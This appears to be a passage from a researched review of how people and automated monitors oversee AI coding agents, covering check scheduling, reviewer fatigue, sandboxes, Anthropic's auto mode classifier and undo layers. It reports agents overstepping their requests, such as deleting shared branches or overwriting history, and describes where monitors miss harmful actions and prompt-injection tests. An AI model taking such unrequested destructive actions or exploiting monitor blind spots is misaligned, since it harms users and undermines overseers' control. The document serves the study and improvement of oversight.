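The answers a request offers also affect what a reviewer can do with the information. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, four people wanted to suggest an alternative when Magentic-UI stopped for approval, rather than just accept or reject. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. In the clean-up, "keep `export.py` but delete the rest" is a better answer than yes or no. If the reviewer answers "don't delete anything",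 the agent should not propose another way to delete the files.

Showing a full request for every command would take too much of people's time. Compared with the short description, the ledger took 16.9 seconds longer per decision and raised the catch rate by 30.8 percentage points. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the earlier calculation of when reading is worthwhile justifies the extra time only if a harmful action causes more than about 15 hours of extra work. If one in 100 is harmful, the threshold is about an hour and a half. Both thresholds are probably too low for daily use, because the calculation leaves out the extra refusals of harmless requests and assumes that people would still catch the same share of harmful ones when they are rare.

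## How often an agent should stop and ask

If a careful review takes half a minute, an agent can't ask for one at every step. Two papers from 2026 use mathematical models to work out when an agent should stop. One model minimises the time taken, and the other treats the user's attention as a limited supply that each request reduces. In both, it is usually best to stop at only some steps. The first model is backed by a user experiment, while the second relies on an assumed fatigue curve.

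### How people check an agent's work

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip, copying invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. The participants checked every step of the first task but only the results of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

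When something had gone wrong, most of them followed the same cycle:

- **Confirming.** The user looks at the current state and decides whether it is right.
- **Diagnosing.** If it is wrong, the user returns to the last point known to be right and inspects the steps in order until the first mistake.
- **Correcting.** The user tells the agent what to change.
- **Redoing.** The agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it.

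In this cycle the user checks steps the agent has already taken, whereas a permission prompt comes before the action.

### A schedule that takes the least time

Suppose a task has *N* steps, and the agent gets step *k* right with probability *p*ₖ if everything before it was right. After one mistake, every later state counts as wrong until the user finds the error. The user has verified the work up to step *i*, and the agent will next stop after step *j*. The expected time from here to a correct finish is

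*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The terms are:

- *c*, the time the user takes to confirm the state after step *j*
- *P*, the chance that every step since the last check went right, which is the product of their success probabilities
- *V*(*j*), the expected time from step *j* to the finish if the agent stops at the best points from then on
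- *F*(*m*), the chance that step *m* is the first to go wrong
- *D*(*m*), the time the user takes to inspect each step from *i* + 1 to *m*
- *R*(*m*), the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*
- *V*(*m* − 1), the expected time still to come after an error at step *m*, when the user has verified the work only up to the step before it

The full formula also includes the time the user spends explaining the correction. Zhou and colleagues leave this time out when they search for a schedule, because the user has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

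The search starts at the end of the task, where no time remains and *V*(*N*) is zero. It then finds the best next check from step *N* − 1, then *N* − 2, and so on back to the start, using the values already calculated. This method, called dynamic programming, avoids comparing every possible schedule. A 16-step task with a compulsory check at the end has 32,768 possible schedules.

### Five steps worked through

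The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a state, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. If the user has verified step 4, only step 5 remains:

*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *V*(4))

*V*(4) appears on both sides because the redone step can fail again. Solving the equation gives 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.5 units.

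If the user has verified step 3, the agent can stop after step 4 or continue to step 5. Stopping after step 4 leads to an expected time of 3.1 units and continuing leads to 2.4, so the agent should continue. Working back to the start in this way gives the whole schedule:

| Verified so far | Best next check | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After step 2 | 7.5 |
| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
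| Steps 1–2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| Steps 1–3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| Steps 1–4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |

The agent therefore stops after step 2 and, if nothing is wrong, runs to the end. The expected time is 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for a check after every step and 9.7 for a single check at the end. These times exclude the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under every schedule.

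A check here always takes one unit of time, but the time it saves depends on how likely an error is and how much work the agent would build on it. There is only a 49% chance that the first two steps both succeed, and without a check the agent would build three more steps on the mistake. There is a 65% chance that the last three steps all succeed, and a check after step 4 could protect only step 5. The exact position matters less, since moving the first check from step 2 to step 1 raises the expected time only to 7.8 units.

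Longer simulations show the same pattern. In a 16-step task where steps 6 to 9 succeeded 75% of the time and the others 90% or 95%, the best schedule put more checks among the less reliable steps. When Zhou and colleagues made later steps slower to confirm, the checks became further apart towards the end. When all steps were equally reliable, the agent had to stop after nearly every step if the success rate was 70% or below, but only once, at the end, if it was 99%. Schedules based on this model will therefore include very few checks as agents become more reliable, even if the rare remaining errors are serious.

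### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with assumed success rates per step of 87.5%, 91% and 93%. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Both runs contained an error in the same position.

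Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was 17% in shopping, 16% in Overcooked and 7% in image editing. Almost all of it came from tasks with early errors. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error was early and about 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was late. Each confirmation was also 38% faster on average, because the user had fewer steps to consider.

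Afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a check at the end, because most agents they had reviewed worked that way, but they did not test approval of every step. Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most commands, so the 13.54% is not an estimate of what its users would save with fewer prompts. Other systems also stop fairly often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

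The only evidence on frequent checking comes from a simulation. Zhou and colleagues placed checks at random, from about one per task to one at nearly every step, and simulated 5,000 runs at each frequency. Both extremes were slow. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random frequency, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions.

The size of the saving also depends on the researchers' choices. The agent's own work took up 78% of the total time, and the researchers had set each step in advance to take 10 or 20 seconds. Checks would save less time with a faster agent. Seven runs of average length would take almost half an hour, but sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the recorded times may include work that nobody waited for.

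Every run in the comparison also contained an error, but the assumed success rates imply that about a third of runs would have none. Extra checks only lengthen error-free runs, so the average saving in practice would probably be smaller.

### What the schedule takes for granted

The model assumes that users recognise an error whenever they check, that the agent can redo any step, and that the only loss is time.

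People often miss errors. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. In the five-step example, 68% of unsupervised runs would contain at least one error. If the user missed half of those errors at a final check, about a third of first attempts would pass with a mistake, and the formula would count them as correct. This isn't necessarily a reason to check less, because a mistake in step 1 may still be visible after step 5. A second check then gives the user another chance to catch it, unless they miss it for the same reason both times.

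The second assumption matters most for actions that can't be undone. Suppose step 4 of the example sends an email. After verifying step 2, the user sees nothing until the agent has finished step 5. By then, there is a 23.5% chance that an error in step 3 or step 4 made the email wrong. In the model, this adds a few units of time, as if the agent could take the email back.

With a compulsory check after step 3, the best schedule would be to check after steps 1, 3 and 5, and the expected time would rise only from 7.5 to 7.8 units. But that check would not catch errors in step 4, which fails 15% of the time. Catching those would take a confirmation prompt that shows the user the finished email before it goes out. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, and would like future versions to include money, risk and emotional burden.

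An agent's success rate doesn't fully determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. Perhaps the second was better at flagging its own mistakes.

All three assumptions fail when a tired reviewer is asked to approve an irreversible action. The model also doesn't account for fatigue, so a user's fifteenth check in the model works as well as the first.

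### When every request uses up attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts that fatigue into a model. A piece of software called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run without a prompt, and the rest go to a person. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of requests *n* they have already handled:

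*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer's capacity, *C*, is the number of requests they can review before they start to miss dangerous actions. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 50% at 50 requests and 20% at 65, where it stays.

Take a made-up set of 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25. The guard ranks the actions fairly well, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among the requests:

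| Requests shown | Dangerous actions among them | Caught by the reviewer | Let through in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Forty requests give the best result. With 10, the reviewer catches everything they see, but five of the ten dangerous actions never reach them. With 100, the reviewer sees all ten dangerous actions but catches only 5.6 on average because of fatigue.

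Fatigue alone does not produce this result, because asking less often makes the user safer only if the software can identify which requests to leave out. If the guard chose the 40 requests at random, only four of them would be dangerous on average. The reviewer would catch 3.8, and the other 6.2 dangerous requests would get through, which is worse than showing all 100.

Turan applied the model to 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, with fixed rules scoring the clear cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku the others. If the reviewer never tired, the cheapest policy was to ask about almost everything, because Turan set the cost of allowing the worst actions at 50 times that of an unnecessary request. With fatigue included, it was safer to ask less often:

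| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if every action goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The losses are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions, 83 of which count as dangerous. In everyday use, far more requests are harmless, so a good guard could leave many more out of review. The order of the actions also matters. For a reviewer who sees everything and has a capacity of 25, the same formula would give a loss of about 51% instead of 57% if the dangerous actions had been spread evenly.

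### Disagreement over what is risky

A threshold is useful only if people broadly agree on which actions are dangerous. Turan had three raters label each of the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

However, a language model played all three raters: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The pragmatic rater called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Since these characters were meant to differ in their tolerance of risk, the figure is weak evidence of how much real developers disagree.

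*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found a similar level of agreement among human raters. Three computer science students read 156 short scenarios and decided whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They were unanimous on 79. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale, was 0.54 for whether the agent should act and 0.44 for the choice among all four responses. Three students are too few to represent users in general, but even with similar training they disagreed on about half of the scenarios.

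The students and the language models differed over actions the user had not requested. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts, and the agent proposes to move a meeting. When the instruction in such scenarios no longer covered the action, the share of the students' votes in favour of acting fell from 81% to 53%. Among the ten language models that judged the same scenarios, the share of answers in favour fell by between 78 and 100 percentage points.

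People sometimes disagree about whether to approve a command because it is riskier on one computer than on another. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players made 409,000 decisions about an agent's commands. One command displayed the settings file that the terminal loads when it starts, and 45.9% of players approved it. Some developers keep access keys in that file, so players who disagreed could each be right about their own machines. Players also blocked a routine command to clear old build output 45% of the time.

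### What researchers have measured

Few of the numbers in either model come from people supervising a real agent:

| Quantity | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| Time to confirm a state or inspect a step (Zhou and colleagues) | Measured with ten people in a pilot study and updated during the experiment |
| Success rate and time per step (Zhou and colleagues) | Estimated from trial runs of agents and, for the times, earlier studies |
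| Share of errors users recognise (Zhou and colleagues) | Assumed to be 100% |
| Reviewer's capacity (Turan) | Assumed to be 10, 25 or 50 requests |
| Reliability when fresh, its decline and its minimum (Turan) | Assumed to be 100%, two points per request and 20% |
| Which actions are dangerous (Turan) | Turan's own judgment |

Turan says the benefit of asking less follows from the assumed curve and calls for a study that fits the curve to real reviewers. The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes looks especially doubtful, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

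Suppose reliability in the made-up example followed theirs, falling in a straight line from 17% to 5% over 50 requests and then staying there. Then 9.2 dangerous actions would get through with ten requests, 8.9 with 40 and 9.2 with 100. Forty would still be best, but the difference would hardly matter. For reviewers like these, better requests or a different reviewer would help far more than a better schedule.

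Attention may also rise before it falls. Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), where reviewers warm up before they tire. In one example, accuracy climbs from 80% to 95% before falling towards 50%. Zhang and colleagues based the shape of this curve on psychological research but simulated the reviewers. Players of the browser game improved over the first few commands and got worse near the end, though by then they were also running out of time. If reviewers of real agents also need to warm up, they may be less accurate when a single prompt arrives after hours of silence.

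*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) uses field data to show that code reviewers approved more of agents' code as they gained experience. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the most experienced tenth, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This is consistent with declining scrutiny, but approval rates alone can't confirm it. Reviews also took longer as reviewers gained experience, perhaps because a backlog had built up.

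### Limits on the number of questions

A simpler way to protect users' attention is to cap the number of times an agent may ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Less, Ask Better* with eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks, where a simulated user revealed preferences only when asked. They penalized each question by one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it wasn't worth asking. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order wastes attention, but a proposed replacement may need their approval.

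Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.8 questions per task. A limit of one to three questions reduced the attention required from users by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task scores. Having the agent check each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the attention required by another 13%. The attention measure relies on another language model's ratings of the questions. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched the measure 75% of the time.

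These were mostly questions about what the user wanted, and the limit did not apply to confirmations that the shop's or airline's rules required. Capping those confirmations would be much riskier, because an agent that had reached the cap would have to either abandon a consequential action or take it without asking.

A limit per agent also doesn't account for other agents waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that can each search for a missing fact, ask the user, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the fact, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. After two failures, the next search has a 10% chance.

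An agent with other work to do may do better by asking early, because it can keep working until the user replies and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When several agents have questions for the same user, the best one to answer first depends on everything else in the queue, so the agents can't decide the order separately. In simulations, a policy that estimated how much pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. But the model assumes that the user always answers correctly, no matter how many questions came before.

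All these schedules also require the agent to stop when it should. Pochampally gave the ten language models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than when it had only judged a proposed action, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tests differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause is unclear. When a written policy specified which actions required asking, the three models Pochampally tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time. A user who wants a prompt before every deletion should therefore write that rule down rather than rely on the agent's judgment of risk.

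## Replacing prompts with sandboxes, automatic review and undo

Even with a better schedule, a person has to answer every remaining prompt. Three other approaches remove most prompts. A sandbox permits anything the agent does within fixed limits. Automatic review sends the agent's actions to a separate model. Undo lets an action run in a form that someone can inspect and reverse. These approaches stop different kinds of harm, but in the repository clean-up none of them would have information about the nightly job.

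### Fixed limits

With Claude Code's sandbox, the user decides beforehand which folders and network addresses shell commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits. Commands that stay within the limits run without a prompt, so the user sees one only when a command needs more access. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal testing.

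That figure measures convenience. A sandbox's safety benefit depends on where the damage would happen. The agent in the clean-up has to change the project folder, so the sandbox would let it delete `export.py` without asking. The sandbox would block the upload unless the user had allowed the destination. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read, and that an agent with a writable project folder can still change the code. The built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools and its connections to other services are not sandboxed unless the user runs the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

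In 42% of the cases of actual or demonstrated harm reported in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the damage reached beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets. This suggests that a sandbox around the project folder could have stopped much of that damage but would have done little in the other cases.

Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work, because programs often need files outside the project. Some have blocked test suites and builds. Several tools then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, which brings the prompt back. The study gave Codex 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage, such as deleting source files, and Codex offered to rerun the command unsandboxed every time. The request showed the command but not the damage, and a user who has just watched an ordinary build fail has good reason to approve it.

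InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues for fixed limits over relying on prompts or a model's judgment alone, though it has revised some of its designs after failures at the boundaries. A fixed limit works as well on the five-hundredth command as on the first, but someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs to do. Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to give agents similar freedom with less configuration.

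### What auto mode reviews

In auto mode, many actions run without any review:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading files, searching, updating the task list | Runs at once |
| Actions under a narrow allow rule, such as running a code formatter | Runs at once |
| Creating or editing files in the project folder | Runs at once, because the user can check and reverse edits through version control |
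| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, handing work to another agent, file changes outside the project | The reviewing model decides |

Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let almost any command run, such as a rule for Python. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had created such a rule, so many of the riskiest commands would otherwise bypass the model's review. The reason for skipping review of edits is weaker, because version control can restore only what someone has saved in it.

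The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model goes over the same information again and reasons through the decision. Both stages use only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway the review, and the output of its tools, which may contain planted instructions. As a result, the review often can't establish where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the review can't determine whether a search returned that name or the agent made it up.

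Auto mode has more than twenty default rules for what to block, including destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. Anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this, since the user may have meant only the local copies. It would probably also stop the agent from deleting shared branches in the repository clean-up. What it would do about `export.py` is harder to predict, because the user did ask the agent to remove unused code.

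When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. If the agent has no way to ask the user, the program ends instead. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked even if the user agrees. To carry them out, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

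At the false-block rate Anthropic reports, about 5,000 ordinary actions would produce twenty mistaken blocks. The return of manual approval is therefore a sign that something unusual is happening, more like a browser's malware warning than a routine prompt. But the user may not have looked at the session for hours and will have to work out what the agent was doing.

### How often the reviewing model is wrong

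Anthropic tested the review on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also lets through about five more of the 52 overreaching actions. With so few cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

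In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the branch's history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the model's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

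Even so, the model separates harmful from harmless actions well. It catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 3.6. People using the best approval screen in the ledger experiment had a *d*′ of 1.77, about half as high. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests.

Outside firms have tested auto mode too. After a trial by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic made changes that cut the share of artificial attacks the model missed from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs separately tested auto mode with 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions, and none succeeded. Without the review, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so most of that result comes from the agents' own resistance.

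### Flagged sessions and the new default

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

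However, users chose their own mode. Developers working on production systems may have preferred manual approval because their work was riskier, so their sessions would contain more serious harm even if they reviewed every request well. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions out of 10,000 of each kind would contain serious harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. The result is consistent with the controlled experiment but doesn't show on its own that auto mode prevented harm.

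Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Its published figures come only from Claude Code, where version control can reverse many mistakes. The error rates could matter more in other apps, because version control can't reverse a sent message.

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally. To do this, a user has to recognise such a change in advance and either switch to manual approval or write a rule for it, which is easy to forget after weeks without prompts. Claude Code administrators can enforce one mode for everyone, so that the organisation does not have to rely on users remembering.

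### Running the action first

Nobody can tell from the text of a command what it will do, and undo addresses this problem, which neither sandboxes nor automatic review solves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* bases its case for undo on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026: 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses. The user's review played a part in 105 of the reports, the model's mistakes in 168 and the harness's failures in 218, with some reports in more than one group. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent. Because people chose to publish these cases, they are better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often.

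The study introduces YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files. YoloFS keeps the agent's changes in a holding area and leaves the original files in place until the user accepts the changes. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier state. Because reading a password can't be undone, YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

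In the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude Code alone let the damage happen ten times and asked the user once. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, as when it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and treated this as normal. The user could still have rejected those changes, but a program stood in for the user, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the damage. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it.

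In the clean-up, the developer would see `export.py` in the list of deleted files and could restore it before accepting the rest. A list of completed changes is more exact than a plan. In the 248-person experiment, participants recognised the failed currency trade more often from its result than from the plan. But a long session could produce hundreds of changes, and the developer might accept them all at once without reading them.

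Caper, which Wu and colleagues describe in *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), puts a second model in place of the user. It works in four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It reports the effects to the reviewing model, including changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys the command read.
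4. If the model finds that the effects fit the user's request, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command damages a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, so blocking the command in that version was always a mistake. They also tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which the obvious way to carry out a request causes harm.

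| System | Hidden-damage tasks that ended in harm | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 19.7% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 14.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 21.2% | – |
| Caper | 7.8% | 6.7% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the auto mode row doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. The YoloFS row apparently leaves out the user's final review, which is an important part of that system's protection.

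The strongest evidence for showing effects comes from a comparison in Caper. Without the report of effects, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, yet 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, the same model blocked 1.0% of the twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. A stricter reviewer could not have achieved both reductions. The decision took a median of 3.2 seconds, about a tenth of the time people needed with the ledger.

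Caper covers only shell commands and can reverse only what happens inside the isolated environment. An email or a payment takes effect elsewhere, so it would still need approval beforehand. A command may also behave differently the next time it runs. In the clean-up, the report would list the deletion of `export.py`, which fits the request, but not the failure of the nightly job on another machine.

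### The dispute over removing prompts

Anthropic defends the change by comparing auto mode with users' actual behaviour. Users approve nearly everything, and auto mode caught 89% of the planted commands, while testers caught 13.6%. For someone who wasn't reading the prompts, a model that misses one overreaching action in six is a clear improvement. Removing harmless requests also makes sense under models of limited attention, provided the software can identify them.

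The best reply comes from Wang and colleagues, who argue that some decisions depend on facts the user never wrote down, which even a more capable model can't find in the request. Most of the auto mode errors examined fit this argument, because they were mistakes about what the user had agreed to. Wang and colleagues also note that researchers improved browser warnings by redesigning them rather than removing them. Another of their arguments is weaker now. In April 2026 they cited a survey of 21 products, none of which relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but four months later auto mode became a default.

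But a prompt brings out the missing fact only if it makes the user think of it. The developer knows about the nightly job and could still approve the deletion. Wang and colleagues would have models filter out the clear cases and raise ambiguities before the task starts, when the user is already thinking about it, rather than prompt constantly.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when it fails. Someone who sees only the rare, difficult cases may lose the skill to judge them or lose track of what the agent has been doing.

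But approving `npm test` forty times a day arguably doesn't keep anyone in practice, and much of the evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include limits on what an agent may do without asking, automatic checks and reviewing finished work in batches, all of which are compatible with fewer prompts. They would also add regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and planted errors that test whether reviewers are paying attention. Planted errors resemble the one remedy that helped people find rare targets in visual searches, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results of these tests to judge workers' performance.

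Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that it is a mistake to make one user the safety mechanism. Intervening is useful only if the user knows the system's limits, can observe what it does and can control it. They want the companies that build agents to provide those conditions, and the organisations that deploy them to give users time, training and the authority to stop the work. Otherwise, the user takes the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

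Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory includes an error that a sandbox, automatic review or undo would probably have missed. An agent calculating the average speed of a group of fruit flies used one fly to represent the whole group, and the answer happened to fall within the accepted range. No single action was dangerous, and a researcher found the mistake only by checking the method afterwards.

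That example supports expert review, but it doesn't show that sharing responsibility catches more errors. In Wolfe's experiments, having two people search together did not solve the problem of rare targets, and each reviewer may rely on the other. Many people also use agents without an organisation to support them. For them, a company that builds in automatic review at least takes over part of the work, but it should then accept part of the responsibility when the review fails.

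Governments and AI companies often favour a compromise in which the agent pauses for a human decision before consequential actions and gains more freedom as it proves reliable. For example, Singapore's government framework for AI agents calls for checkpoints at high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. This keeps people involved where a mistake would do the most harm, without asking them about every test run.

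Someone still has to recognise which actions are consequential. A firm rule to ask before every deletion avoids that judgment but adds more prompts. An agent would also need a long record of safe actions to justify letting it act without asking. Even if every deletion carries the same risk, it would need about 3,000 harmless deletions in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 does damage. A record from practice folders would be weak evidence of its safety on a production server.
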